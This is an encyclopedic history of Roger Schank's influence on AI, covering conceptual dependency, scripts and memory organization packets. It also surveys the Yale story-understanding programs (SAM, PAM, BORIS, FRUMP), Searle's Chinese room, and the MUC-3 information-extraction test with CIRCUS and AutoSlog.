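# Roger Schank's influence: his students, story-understanding programs and case-based reasoning

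## Schank's theory of understanding and the Yale group

Roger Schank (1946–2023) was an American researcher in artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology. He held that a computer cannot understand language from grammar and word meanings alone, because much of what readers get from a text comes from what they already know, such as what people do in restaurants, why they want money and what usually follows a car crash. In the 1970s and 1980s he and his students tried to write that knowledge down in a form a program could use. Their programs answered questions about short stories, pulled facts out of news reports and made new recipes by altering old ones. The work contributed to information extraction, in which a program fills a fixed table of facts from free text, and to case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving a similar past one and adapting its solution.

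Schank taught at Stanford from 1968 to 1973 and at Yale from 1974 to 1989, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Professor Emeritus Roger Schank Passes Away*. He then moved to Northwestern University, where he set up the Institute for the Learning Sciences and chaired the computer science department.

### Conceptual dependency

People can express the same thought in many sentences. Schank found it implausible that memory stores each wording separately and constantly checks one against another, so he looked for a single form into which all of them would translate. This led him to develop conceptual dependency at Stanford, a notation that represents the meaning of a sentence independently of its wording. According to Lytinen's *Conceptual Dependency and Its Descendants* (1992), the notation rests on two assumptions, that sentences with the same meaning get the same representation and that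 the representation explicitly includes anything a reader can infer from the sentence.

The notation replaces each English verb with one primitive act, or a combination of several, from a small set. ATRANS is the transfer of possession, ownership or control, PTRANS is the transfer of an object from one place to another, and MTRANS is the transfer of information. INGEST covers eating, drinking, breathing and smoking, and MOVE is the movement of a body part. Each act has slots that accept only certain kinds of filler.

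The group's favourite example was a pair of sentences with identical grammar:

| Slot | "John gave Mary a book" | "John gave Mary a kiss" |
|---|---|---|
| Act | ATRANS | MOVE |
| Actor | John | John |
| Object | the book | John's lips |
| From | John | John |
| To | Mary (who now has the book) | Mary (whom the lips now touch) |

John fills two slots in the book sentence because Schank assumed that a giver already has the thing he gives. The kiss involves no change of possession, and its column follows the pattern Schank used for "John touched Mary with his hand", a MOVE that ends in physical contact.

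Christopher Riesbeck, a doctoral student of Schank's at Stanford, wrote a parser for the program MARGIE that could distinguish giving an object from giving a kiss. Its dictionary entry for "give" held a handful of if-then rules, which Riesbeck (1986) describes in *From Conceptual Analyzer to Direct Memory Access Parsing*. The first rule set up a transfer with the subject of the sentence as its actor. If a physical object followed the verb, that object became the thing transferred; if a person followed, that person became the recipient. If an action such as a kiss followed, the subject was doing that action to the recipient. The parser therefore produced the same structure for "John gave Mary a kiss" as for "John kissed Mary", without building the syntactic trees that most research on language concentrated on at the time.

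Schank wanted few acts so that a program would need fewer inference rules. Without them, a program needs separate rules for inferring that people know what they see, what they hear and what they read. With MTRANS, which represents any transfer of information, it needs only the rule that the receiver probably has the information in long-term memory afterward. Schank accepted a proposed act only if it brought inferences that no existing act covered. The scheme also resolved some old puzzles. Linguists had argued over whether "buy" or "sell" is the more basic concept. In Schank's notation neither is, because both are represented as a transfer of money and a transfer of goods, joined by a causal link.

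The number of primitive acts varied from one account to another. *The Fourteen Primitive Actions and Their Inferences* (Schank, 1973) argued that fourteen were enough for any sentence. Two years later, Schank's *The Primitive ACTs of Conceptual Dependency* gave twelve, including a new one called PLAN, and Lytinen's survey lists eleven. Schank was relaxed about this and defended only the order of magnitude. A more basic difficulty was that every act has an instrument that is itself an act, so that John gives the book by moving his hand, which he does by moving his muscles, and so on without end. Schank's remedy was to draw only as many of these steps as the purpose required. He also conceded that words such as "drive" and "dance" have no simple meaning in the notation, because each names a whole routine.

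By 1992, according to Lytinen, who had written one of the later Yale programs, nobody seemed to believe the strong claim anymore, that a dozen acts could underlie all human languages. Researchers did continue to choose representations for the inferences they make easy.

### Scripts, plans and goals

A program can represent the meaning of each sentence in a text and still miss how the sentences are connected. Charles Rieger's MEMORY, an early program built on conceptual dependency, had this problem. It applied sixteen kinds of inference rules to every incoming sentence and connected sentences when their inferences matched. This sometimes worked, but the number of inferences exploded, and the program had no way to distinguish likely inferences from unlikely ones. Lytinen gives the example "John picked up the menu. He decided on the fish." People pick things up to read them, to move them out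 of the way or to swat flies with them, but MEMORY lacked the common knowledge that people pick up a menu to read it.

Schank moved to Yale in 1974 to work on models of human memory with the social psychologist Robert Abelson, as Lehnert, one of the group's first students, recalls in the memoir *Cognition, Computers, and Car Bombs*. Their answer to the menu problem was to store the likely inferences together in advance. Schank and Abelson's *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) proposed scripts for mundane situations and plans for novel ones, and their book *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding* (1977) gave the full theory.

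A script is a stored sequence of events expected in a familiar situation. Bower (1979), a psychologist who tested the idea with John Black and Terrence Turner, gives riding a bus and visiting a dentist as examples and supposes that each person acquires hundreds of them. The one that everybody cites is the restaurant:

| Part of the script | Content |
|---|---|
| Roles | customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner |
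| Props | tables, menu, food, check, money |
| Entry conditions | the customer is hungry and has money |
| Scenes | entering, ordering, eating, paying, leaving |
| Results | the customer is no longer hungry and has less money; the owner has more |

Each scene is a chain of primitive acts. In the entering scene, the customer goes into the restaurant (PTRANS), looks at the tables (ATTEND), decides where to sit (MBUILD, the act of forming a new thought), goes to the table (PTRANS) and sits down (MOVE). A script can also have several tracks for variants of the routine. The customer pays before sitting down in a fast-food restaurant and afterwards in a coffee shop.

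With the restaurant script stored, the program can connect the menu and the fish. The first sentence matches a step in the script's ordering scene, so the program retrieves the script and puts John in the customer's role. The second sentence matches a later step in the same scene, where the customer chooses a dish. The text omits the step between them, in which John reads the menu, so the program adds it to its record of the story. If the next sentence has John paying the check, the program uses the script to fill in the events in between: the waiter took the order to the cook, the cook prepared the fish, the waiter brought it and John ate it. The program can then answer a question about John eating the fish, although no sentence mentions it. SAM, the group's first script-based program, worked on this principle.

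Scripts help only with routine situations. Lytinen gives an example that falls outside them: "Willa was hungry. She picked up the Michelin guide." One could write a script for looking up restaurants in guidebooks, but it would be odd to suppose that everyone has one. Schank and Abelson used goals and plans to handle such stories. They sorted goals into types, again according to the inferences each type allows: satisfaction goals such as hunger, which recur; enjoyment goals such as travel; achievement goals such as possessions; and goals that people pursue only as a means to another goal. This last type includes knowing a fact, getting near a thing and getting control of a thing. The theory had a standard set of methods for these goals, including asking, threatening and appealing to a family tie.

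A general plan for using anything connects those pieces. To use a thing, a person has to know where it is, get to it, get control of it, prepare it and then do whatever it is for. Willa is hungry and could satisfy her hunger by following the restaurant script, but to use a restaurant she must first know where one is. She can find that out from a guidebook, and to use the guidebook she must get control of it, so she picks it up. The program finds this connection by working down from the goal, whereas MEMORY could have found it only by chance.

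### From scripts to memory

Schank and Abelson meant scripts as a theory of human memory as well as a programming device, so experiments could test the idea. If people store the standard events of a dentist's visit once, in a script, rather than in each separate memory, they should have trouble recalling which of those events a particular story mentioned. Bower, Black and Turner gave people stories about visits to doctors and dentists that sometimes left out scenes such as the waiting room. The readers confused what they had read with what they could have assumed.

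They also mixed up the doctor stories with the dentist stories, which was a problem for the theory because doctor and dentist were separate scripts with nothing connecting them. A general script for visits to health professionals could link the two, but Lytinen thinks this would stretch the idea of a script well past its original sense. Separate scripts also made learning harder to explain. The restaurant script had a scene for ordering food and the department-store script had one for ordering merchandise, but nothing recorded that both are kinds of ordering. A person who discovers that politeness gets better service from waiters will try it on shop clerks, whereas a program with separate scripts would have to learn it again for shops.

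In *Dynamic Memory* (1982) Schank replaced the self-contained script with the memory organization packet, or MOP. A MOP groups similar experiences, reuses what it can from more general packets, and files each experience by how it differs from the norm. The old doctor script was a single block containing a medical problem, an appointment, the journey, the waiting room, treatment and payment. The new doctor packet contains only the parts specific to doctors, which are the medical problem, the doctor's waiting room and the treatment. Making an appointment and sitting in a waiting room belong to a packet for visits to professional offices, which also covers lawyers. Going there and paying belong to a still more general packet for getting a service, which also covers car washes.

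This arrangement lets one experience remind a person of another. Someone who waits two hours to see a lawyer, for example, stores that episode under the shared waiting-room scene, filed by its unusual feature, the two-hour wait. Schank called such a feature an index. When the same person waits two hours for a dentist years later, the same scene and index bring back the memory of the lawyer. Under the 1977 theory, the person would have stored the episode in the lawyer script, where nothing about a dentist could lead to it.

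Riesbeck describes the earlier programs as having knowledge but no memory. SAM could process a story twice in exactly the same way, with no sign the second time that it had processed it before. Riesbeck wanted it to recognise a repeated story, as a person recognises an old joke. A MOP, by contrast, changes with use because each new experience adds something to it.

Sometimes one situation reminds a person of another that shares no scenes with it. Schank collected many examples, including one in which talk of a marijuana shortage that ended once the price had risen by a quarter reminded someone of the oil crisis. For such cases he proposed a separate structure, the thematic organization packet, which combines a pattern of goals and plans with the circumstances in which it applies.

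The psychological evidence for these thematic structures is mixed. Colleen Seifert and colleagues had people read pairs of stories built on the same proverb, such as shutting the barn door after the horse has gone, and measured whether answering an item from one story sped up the answer to an item from the other. There was no significant effect until the experimenters told readers to think about the themes and rate how alike the stories were. So people can use a shared theme to get from one story to another, but they do not seem to do it automatically, even though the strong form of the theory requires it.

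### The Yale group

The Yale AI Project took shape within months of Schank's arrival. In the summer of 1975, with SAM just about running, it sent Riesbeck, Richard Cullingford, Robert Wilensky, Wendy Lehnert, James Meehan and Dick Proudfoot to a conference at MIT. The group already knew that its approach differed from that of most of the field. Schank and Abelson divided researchers into "neats", who want orderly formal systems, and "scruffies", who accept that the world is messy, and the Yale students were scruffies. In 1978 Schank debated the linguist Noam Chomsky at Tufts University. Chomsky sought formal accounts of syntax, while Schank insisted that meaning drives language and that the test of a theory is a working system. Lehnert recalls no common ground between them.

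Most of the group's ideas are associated with a particular program, and most of the programs with an individual student. The years given are those of the dissertation or main publication.

| Name | Program or role | Later post |
|---|---|---|
| Christopher Riesbeck | parsers, from MARGIE (1975) to DMAP (1985); came with a Stanford doctorate | Northwestern |
| Richard Cullingford | SAM, stories that follow scripts (1978) | University of Connecticut |
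| Wendy Lehnert | question answering for SAM | University of Massachusetts Amherst |
| Robert Wilensky | PAM, stories about goals and plans (1978) | University of California, Berkeley |
| Gerald DeJong | FRUMP, news summaries (1979) | University of Illinois |
| Jaime Carbonell | POLITICS, political events (1979) | Carnegie Mellon |
| Janet Kolodner | CYRUS, a memory for episodes (1980) | Georgia Tech |
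| Michael Lebowitz | IPP, news stories about terrorism (1980) | Columbia |
| Michael Dyer | BORIS, longer stories, with Lehnert (1983) | University of California, Los Angeles |
| Kristian Hammond | CHEF, recipes from remembered recipes (1986) | Northwestern |

The programs in this table span the shift from scripts to MOPs. Riesbeck groups SAM, PAM, FRUMP and POLITICS together as programs that applied a fixed stock of knowledge to each text. IPP and BORIS built new memory structures as they processed texts, and kept them.

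## SAM, PAM and BORIS: programs that answered questions about stories

### SAM and the lobster

SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) read stories, a few sentences long, about someone eating out. Lehnert's *What Makes Sam Run?* (1975) works through one in which John goes to a restaurant and a hostess seats him and gives him a menu. The waiter comes to the table, John orders lobster, the service is quick, and John leaves a large tip and goes. The story doesn't mention a cook, a bill, or John eating anything.

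An analyser first translated each sentence into conceptual dependency, Schank's notation for meaning. "John went to a restaurant" became a PTRANS in which John moves himself to the inside of a restaurant. Cullingford's script applier then compared that structure with the patterns in the restaurant script. The pattern for entering had a blank for the person and ignored how he travelled and where he came from, so "John walked into Leone's" would also have matched it.

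The script applier matched the later sentences in the same way and filled in the steps between them, such as John eating the lobster. This produced a causal chain in which each state made the next action possible and each action brought about the next state. SAM answered questions from this chain and the script, without going back to the original sentences.

Lehnert wrote the question answering, and much of the difficulty lay in working out the point of a question. "No" is a correct answer to "Did the waiter give John a menu?", but not a useful one. SAM answered that the hostess gave it to him. Lehnert's rule was to prefer variation over expectation. In the script, customers always get a menu, but the person who hands it over can vary. The program therefore treated the question as being about the waiter, searched the chain for the transfer of the menu and reported who had made it.

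When asked what happened when a given event occurred, SAM printed the chain of events from that one up to the next one the story mentioned. Asked what happened when the hostess gave John the menu, SAM replied that John read the menu, and that the waiter saw him at the table and went over. SAM answered "why" questions using a small hierarchy of goals with eating at the top. The next level contained the subgoals of going to the restaurant, being seated, ordering, paying and leaving, and the level below that contained minor steps such as getting a menu.

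| Question | Place of the action in the hierarchy | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did John go to a restaurant? | a subgoal on the way to eating | so he could eat |
| Why did the hostess give John a menu? | a minor step on the way to ordering | so he could order |
| Why did John pay the bill? | a subgoal after eating, with leaving next | so he could leave |

A version from later in 1975 also had scripts for buses and subways. In its most ambitious story, John takes a bus to New York, has his pocket picked on the subway, eats lasagna at Leone's, finds he cannot pay and has to wash dishes. SAM expanded nine sentences into 56 main events and traced the missing money back to the theft. This took about eight minutes on a computer with no other users. Schank's *Where's the AI?*, which discusses a 1976 version that read newspaper stories, calls SAM "very slow".

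Lehnert was later blunt about the limits of the version the group took to MIT in the summer of 1975. It had one script and only the words needed for its two or three stories. Nobody had tested its question-answering rules beyond the questions it was shown answering. It could tell a lobster from a waitress but not from a hamburger, because it classed both dishes simply as food. The students also wrote the stories to fit the program, keeping to the script and using a tiny vocabulary and sentences that the analyser could handle.

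Lehnert says nobody at Yale meant to mislead anyone about this. They built SAM to show that scripts could work as a memory structure, and a prototype was enough for that purpose. But prepared answers are weak evidence even for that, because, as Lehnert concedes, a simple lookup table could have produced the same output. Tests on new stories and new questions would have provided stronger evidence. Lehnert told her students what her own teachers had told her, that one must walk before one can run, but she grew increasingly uneasy because there had been no progress on the robustness problem after as much as fifteen years.

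### PAM: explaining what no script covers

SAM could not answer some questions even about restaurant stories. The restaurant script includes ordering food, but it cannot explain why John chose a hamburger. It also contains nothing to explain why he sues if his chair collapses. In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, Schank and Abelson accepted that nobody could write a script for every story.

Wilensky's program PAM (Plan Applier Mechanism) implemented their theory of goals and plans. In one of his stories, John needs money. He gets a gun, walks into a liquor store and tells the owner he wants some money. The owner hands it over and John leaves.

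The first sentence supplied John's goal of having money. Getting a gun does not achieve that goal, so PAM looked for a plan in which a gun would be useful. One of its stored methods for getting something from another person was to threaten them, and a weapon makes a threat possible. PAM could then explain walking into the store as a way for John to get near someone who had money. It interpreted his words to the owner as a threat, although they only state what he wants. PAM also assigned the owner the goal of staying unhurt, and explained handing over the money as a plan for achieving it.

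PAM recorded these goals, so it could retell the robbery from John's or the owner's point of view. John's version began with his need for cash, and the owner's began with a man coming in and threatening him.

A gun would be just as useful for hunting, but PAM inferred robbery because it had an unmet goal of getting money and a stored plan that linked a gun to that goal. It could therefore explain only what the goals and plans Wilensky gave it allowed for. In 1986 Wilensky's student Peter Norvig finished a program that used a single inference procedure for every kind of text and kept all the specialised knowledge in a separate database. It reproduced some of the earlier programs' inferences, and improved on others, without being tuned for the particular text.

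### BORIS and the divorce

SAM's stories were mostly about routine events, and PAM's were mostly about characters' plans. Dyer worked with Lehnert to build BORIS for stories that combined routines and plans with friendships, obligations and feelings. He described the program in a 1983 book.

BORIS's best-known story is about two old college roommates, Richard and Paul. Richard once borrowed money from Paul and never repaid it. Years later Paul writes to say that his wife, Sarah, wants a divorce, along with the house, the car, the children and alimony. He hopes that Richard, the only lawyer he knows, will do him a favour. They arrange to have lunch, but on the way Richard nearly runs over an old man and is so shaken that he gets drunk at the restaurant and spills coffee on Paul. He drives Paul home to change, where they find Sarah in the bedroom with another man. Paul is horrified, then realises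 that this is a blessing, because he now has a witness.

The story never says that Richard is a lawyer. The program had to infer this from the letter, the favour and the fact that people in a divorce need legal help. The unpaid loan gave Richard a reason to agree. The program used knowledge about restaurants to recognise the spilled coffee as a departure from the routine, and knowledge about drinking to explain it. The bedroom scene required the most knowledge. Adultery breaks an obligation of marriage, which accounts for Paul's distress, but it also counts against Sarah in court, and Richard has seen it. The program had to connect the marriage to the court case to make sense of the word "blessing".

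Dyer added structures for patterns of planning and failure that people often sum up in a stock phrase, such as "a close call" for the near miss with the old man and "caught red-handed" for what happened to Sarah.

BORIS handled two stories of this length, both about divorces. In the second, the husband finds his wife with another man before he runs into an old roommate who turns out to be a lawyer. Changing the order of events was a better test than asking SAM its prepared questions, but the two plots share most of their elements, so success on both is little evidence of how BORIS would have handled a story about, say, an inheritance.

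### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle aimed one of the best-known arguments about artificial intelligence at Schank's work. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) accepted the use of computers to test theories of the mind but rejected what he called "strong AI", the claims that a machine running a program that answers questions about a story literally understands the story, and that the program explains how people understand it.

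In a familiar example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people say no, although the answer isn't in the story. Schank's programs could give the same answer.

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first batch by their shapes.
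2. A third batch arrives with more rules, which tell him which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules the program and his symbols the answers.
3. In time his answers become as good as those of a native speaker.
4. He still understands no Chinese, and he has done everything that a computer running the program does.
5. So running a program is not enough for understanding, and the computer does not understand the stories either.

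Searle argues more cautiously against the second claim. He says he has not ruled out that human understanding involves such symbol manipulation, but that nobody has given a reason to think it does.

Searle's room copies the layout of SAM, which had printed a paraphrase of the lobster story in Chinese. But Searle wrote that "nothing that follows depends upon the details of Schank's programs", and applied the argument equally to SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for conversing about toy blocks, to Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA, and to any other computer simulation of the mind. Step 3 allows for perfect answers from the program, so a version of SAM with a thousand scripts and a full dictionary would have met Lehnert's complaints without affecting Searle's argument.

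The objection that Searle discusses at most length is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Defenders can say that his head now contains two systems, one of which understands Chinese. Searle replies that the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. The central disagreement is whether a rich enough set of rules would amount to knowing what the word refers to, as defenders think. Searle's example makes that hard to believe but does not rule it out.

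The journal printed replies from the Yale side. Schank agreed that none of the group's programs truly understood anything yet, and that none therefore explained human understanding, but he did not accept that no program ever could understand. Abelson thought Searle was making light of how hard it is to write rules that give sensible answers. He argued that the understanding lay in the rules, and that a child learning to add is also applying rules. Wilensky argued that a system can understand something even if the person carrying out its steps does not. Schank's concession matters most for the history, because he gave up the claim that SAM understood its stories and kept only the hope that a later program might.

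### Linguists, neats and scruffies

The linguists Elan Dresher and Norbert Hornstein had a different complaint. In 1976 they argued in the journal *Cognition* that work like Schank's and Winograd's had contributed nothing to the scientific study of language. In their view, a science of language looks for the principles that all human languages share and that let children learn a language, and a program can perform a task with language without containing any such principles. Schank and Wilensky answered that this definition left out what they were studying, how people get meaning from what they hear and read. They saw no reason that a theory of that process had to start from a theory of grammar.

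Abelson gave a wider version of this answer in a keynote address to the Cognitive Science Society (1981), which made the labels "neat" and "scruffy" widely known. He credited them to a colleague he did not name but thought easy to guess. He argued against the neats that elegant formal systems tend to work in one small area but not beyond it. Anthropologists had found that a few features, such as sex and generation, precisely described the words for relatives in many societies. They hoped to analyse whole cultures this way, but apart from pronouns they found little else that could be described so precisely. Abelson thought formal linguistics was making the same mistake, and said that no one could learn what a double play is in baseball by studying the physics of an idealised bat and ball.

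Abelson admitted that scruffy work risked looking sloppy and ad hoc to other people, and people did call SAM ad hoc. His examples are a good reason to study messy problems, but they do not show that a particular messy program has explained one. Dresher and Hornstein had asked what general principle the programs revealed, and a system built around three stories was little help in answering that.

### Scripts in human memory

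Scripts were more successful as a psychological theory. Bower, Black and Turner found that readers confused what a story had said with what usually happens. They also asked students to list the events in routines such as eating out or attending a lecture, and the lists agreed closely. When people recalled stories with some of the steps out of order, they tended to move those steps back toward their usual places. They remembered obstacles, such as a menu in a language the customer cannot read, better than routine steps.

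*Why Do We Do What We Do?* (Galambos and Black, 1981) examined the reasons people give for actions in everyday routines. Some actions make a later one possible and others serve the main goal, much as in Lehnert's hierarchy. But people also gave reasons from outside the routine, which the researchers took as a sign that memory stores some actions at a more general level than the individual script. Schank was developing a similar idea with memory organization packets.

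Neuroscientists have since looked for scripts in the brain. *Memory templates*, in eLife, summarises an experiment in which Masís-Obando and colleagues scanned people while they watched or listened to stories set in restaurants and airports, and again while they retold them. The researchers looked for patterns of activity that belonged to the general routine and not to one story. People recalled more of the details when these patterns were stronger in a forward part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead.

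Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Event Scripts’ Structure Our Personal Memories* (2025) brought this research to a wider public. Columbia News describes a related study at Columbia University, for which researchers wrote sixteen audio stories of three to four minutes. Each combined one of four places (a restaurant, an airport, a grocery store or a lecture hall) with one of four social events (a breakup, a marriage proposal, a business deal or a romantic first meeting). According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News, activity in several brain regions, including parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, followed the scripts for both the places and the social events. Listeners normally divided a story about a marriage proposal in a restaurant into the stages of the proposal. When told to attend to the restaurant routine, they divided it more by events such as ordering and the arrival of the food,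 and their prefrontal cortex activity shifted accordingly.

These experiments are good evidence that people know the usual order of events and use it to follow and remember stories. They do not show that the brain stores this order as chains of primitive acts, or that programmers could write down enough of it by hand, as the Yale programs required. The Columbia result even counts against SAM's design, because SAM's programmers fixed the scene boundaries in its restaurant script in advance, whereas the listeners moved theirs depending on what they were listening for.

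## FRUMP and CIRCUS: programs tested on real news

### FRUMP on the news wire

SAM, PAM and BORIS read stories that their makers had written or chosen. Gerald DeJong, another of Schank's students, connected a program to the United Press International (UPI) news wire and let it read whatever arrived. In *Skimming Stories in Real Time*, DeJong (1979) complained that researchers kept building toy systems and promising that these needed only more words and knowledge to become practical. Nobody had extended one that far, which he took as a sign that the design was wrong.

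His program, FRUMP (Fast Reading Understanding and Memory Program), skimmed stories. SAM had been designed to account for every event in a story, which made it slow and prone to failure. For each kind of news story, FRUMP had a sketchy script that listed only the few events worth reporting. The script for demonstrations had six: the demonstrators arrive, they march, the police arrive, the demonstrators tell their target their views, they attack the target, and they attack the police. FRUMP looked for these events and ignored the rest of the text.

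DeJong also changed how the program read sentences. SAM's parser had to work out what a sentence meant before the script could help much. In FRUMP, a module called the predictor used the script to predict what kind of fact should come next, and a module called the substantiator looked for that fact in the text. For example, a report might say that Syrian soldiers "fired mortars at Israeli positions". The verb "fire" can mean to shoot, to dismiss from a job or to bake clay. With the fighting script active, the predictor predicted a shooting, so the program chose that sense and then looked in front of the verb for Syria, Israel or one of their allies. If the text did not contain the fact, the substantiator tried to infer it. When a report said only that someone flew to South Africa, it inferred that the traveller had set out from home.

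All of this depends on having the right script, and nobody can predict the next story on a news wire. FRUMP had to find a script in the first paragraph or give up on the story. DeJong gave it three ways to do so, which he illustrated with the script for arrests:

| Clue in the text | Example | Link to the arrest script |
|---|---|---|
| A word for the whole situation | "John Doe was arrested" | one sense of "arrest" stands for the script |
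| A script already in use | a bank robbery, after which the suspect "was caught" | the robbery script predicts an arrest |
| A central event | police apprehend a suspect in a drugstore | the arrest script lists this event as a key one |

When a sentence described a script's central event, FRUMP found the script by passing the sentence's meaning through a decision tree. Adding scripts therefore barely slowed the search, whereas SAM, at worst, had to check every script. Because the tree worked on meanings, FRUMP could recognize an event without a keyword. For example, it summarized a report that the Chilean government had "seized operational and financial control" of the American share in a copper mine by saying that Chile had nationalized an American mine. It could produce summaries in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese from the same stored meaning.

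DeJong reported that FRUMP, with 48 scripts, correctly processed about 10% of UPI stories on a typical day, using 10 to 20 seconds of computer time for each. Mauldin (1991) explains in *Retrieval Performance in FERRET* that "correctly" meant getting the main theme. DeJong thought that scripts could in principle handle about half of the stories on the wire. They could not handle editorials, whose arguments tend to depend on an unexpected detail, or human-interest stories, such as one about the man listed last in the Madison telephone book. Votes in a legislature were also difficult because the point of the story is what the bill says, which could be anything, even though the procedure is always the same.

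His count for a single day, April 5, 1979, is less flattering:

| UPI stories over 24 hours | Number |
|---|---|
| Arrived on the wire | 368 |
| News of a kind that a script could cover | 121 |
| Covered by one of FRUMP's scripts | 29 |
| Processed correctly | 11 |

That is 3% of the stories on the wire. DeJong pointed out that unusually few of the day's stories suited scripts, but FRUMP correctly handled only 38% of the stories for which it had a script. Its vocabulary was about 1,100 words. Missing words caused eleven of the errors, missing scripts caused nine, and complicated sentences caused only two. DeJong concluded that the largest obstacle was the labour of adding another four or five thousand words.

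Some of the mistakes support him. When the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told visiting senators that his country had once tested a neutron bomb, FRUMP summarized the story as an attack on Russia by Russian bombers, because its only script for bombs was the one for war. After DeJong added a script for weapons tests and the words it needed, FRUMP summarized the story correctly.

A story about the girdle designer Paula Blatt was a worse problem. It began by saying that pantyhose had killed her business and that she was planning a comeback. FRUMP skipped the words it could not interpret, joined "killed" to "Paula Blatt" and reported her death. DeJong admitted that no new script would fix this, because nobody could have anticipated the story. A grammatical analysis would have shown that the object of "killed" was her business, but he refused to add one because FRUMP's central idea was to do without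 it. He hoped that a program like Wilensky's PAM would someday supply better predictions.

### From POLITICS to text search

Jaime Carbonell, who helped with the part of FRUMP that wrote summaries, also built a program called POLITICS. It interpreted political events through an ideology, which it represented largely as a ranking of goals. Given the news that Congress had voted to fund the Trident nuclear submarine, it could answer questions about the vote as an American conservative or as a liberal, and reach opposite conclusions about whether to build the submarine. Carbonell left Yale in 1979 for Carnegie Mellon University, where he became a leading figure in machine translation and language technology.

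Michael Mauldin, his doctoral student, used FRUMP's method to search text. A keyword search for "launch" misses an article that uses "liftoff" instead, and it may return one about Congress launching a probe of NASA. Mauldin's program, FERRET, ran a simplified FRUMP on every text and on the user's question, then compared the resulting structures. He tried it on 1,065 short astronomy texts from a radio program. DeJong's scripts, written for world affairs, were of little use for these texts, so a graduate student spent about 40 hours writing five new ones. FERRET also looked up unfamiliar words in a dictionary and learned further scripts from half of the texts, and Mauldin tested it on the other half.

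Mauldin reported that precision, the share of retrieved texts that were relevant, rose from 35% with keywords to 48% with FERRET. Recall, the share of relevant texts that the search found, rose from 19.4% to 52.4%. These gains are large, but the evidence for them is weak. Students wrote the 44 test questions in ordinary English, and FERRET's parser could not handle 22 of them. The precision figures therefore cover only the other 22, of which 16 had to be reworded for the parser.

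The recall figures come from five questions, because someone had to read the whole test collection to find every relevant text. On those five, FERRET without its learned scripts had a recall of 20.0%, almost the same as keyword search, so the hand-written scripts contributed almost nothing to the gain over keyword search. Mauldin later created Lycos, a word-matching search engine that was one of the first on the web.

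### CIRCUS and the terrorism test

DeJong and Mauldin each graded their own program. In May 1991, fifteen teams, twelve from industry and three from universities, instead took part in a shared test, the Third Message Understanding Conference (MUC-3), funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. *A Performance Evaluation of Text Analysis Technologies* (Lehnert and Sundheim, 1991) describes the task. Each program read 100 unseen news articles about Latin America and identified those that described terrorist incidents, a subject Michael Lebowitz's IPP had handled at Yale a decade before. For each incident, it filled in a table with up to 18 slots, such as the date, place, weapon, attackers and victims. The teams had 1,300 practice articles with the correct tables attached.

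Wendy Lehnert, by then a professor at the University of Massachusetts, entered a system built around a sentence analyser called CIRCUS. CIRCUS produced nothing until it reached a trigger word. A definition of "kidnapped", for instance, could specify that in a passive sentence the noun after "by" names the kidnapper, if it is a person or an organisation. The dictionary had 5,407 words, of which 286 were triggers. A set of 139 handwritten rules then sorted the fragments CIRCUS produced into incidents and filled in the tables.

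Much of this came from Yale. Riesbeck's parser had also kept its rules with individual words and done without syntactic trees. One module even used some case-based reasoning, comparing the output with patterns from earlier articles and proposing incidents that the rules had missed. But Lehnert's group dropped SAM's attempt to reconstruct the story, so CIRCUS did not fill in missing events or build a causal chain. It looked for the items in the table, much as FRUMP had looked for those in a sketchy script.

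In *University of Massachusetts*, their team's report on the test, Lehnert, Cardie and colleagues wrote that the system had the highest recall and combined score of the fifteen. Its recall was 51% and its precision 62%, against averages of 25% and 54%. If the articles contained 100 facts, a system with these scores would find 51 and miss 49. It would report about 82 facts, of which 31 would be wrong. Lehnert and Sundheim suspected that even an experienced person would not get above 85% recall, because people disagree about the right answers.

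The precision figure makes the system look more accurate than it was, because the official scoring penalised an invented incident for only one slot and ignored the rest of the table. CIRCUS's team submitted 215 tables, and 108 of them matched no real incident. The case-based module accounted for 64 of these. The module raised recall by four points, but the group abandoned it the following year because it produced so many false incidents.

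Lehnert took the result as hard evidence for Schank's old claim that linguists cared too much about syntactic trees. It shows that a program could do well at this task without them, but not that trees were a mistake, because a close competitor parsed every sentence in full, with a dictionary ten times the size. It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to the method, because the team had put in 2.25 person-years, about twice the average. When a colleague asked Lehnert whether they had won because they had the best system or because they had worked harder, she could not say.

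Rivals were impressed all the same. SRI International, a research institute in California, had entered a program that tried to understand each text as a whole. It had the best precision of any entry but mediocre recall, and took 36 hours to process 100 articles. In *SRI International*, Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues recall noticing that the Massachusetts group did far less analysis and got better results. Only about a tenth of the text mattered for the task, so most of SRI's effort went into irrelevant sentences. They then built FASTUS, which looked for phrases and simple patterns and processed 100 articles in 11 minutes. At the next conference, in 1992, it matched Lehnert's system.

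Hobbs and colleagues called FASTUS an information extraction system rather than a text understanding system. Lehnert was also frank about the limits of CIRCUS, writing that it understood terrorism about as well as SAM had understood restaurants. When a text mentioned the killing of two birds, CIRCUS had no entry for "bird", so it treated the word as a name and recorded a murder. It was still far more robust than SAM because it could extract useful facts from long sentences that nobody had prepared for it.

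There was serious doubt about whether anyone could adapt CIRCUS to a new subject. Three skilled people had spent about 1,500 hours on its terrorism dictionary, and a system for reading about company takeovers would have needed a different one. Lehnert promised her graduate students that she would never ask them to build another.

### Learning the knowledge from text

One of those students, Ellen Riloff, found a way to avoid most of the work. Her program AutoSlog took a fact from one of the correct tables, such as "terrorists" for the kidnappers, and found the first sentence in the article that contained the word. If the sentence said that terrorists had kidnapped some peasants, AutoSlog turned the words around "terrorists" into a general pattern for finding kidnappers. Many of its patterns were useless. For example, a sentence saying that a kidnapping victim was a member of a political party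 led it to treat the verb "was" as a sign of a kidnapping.

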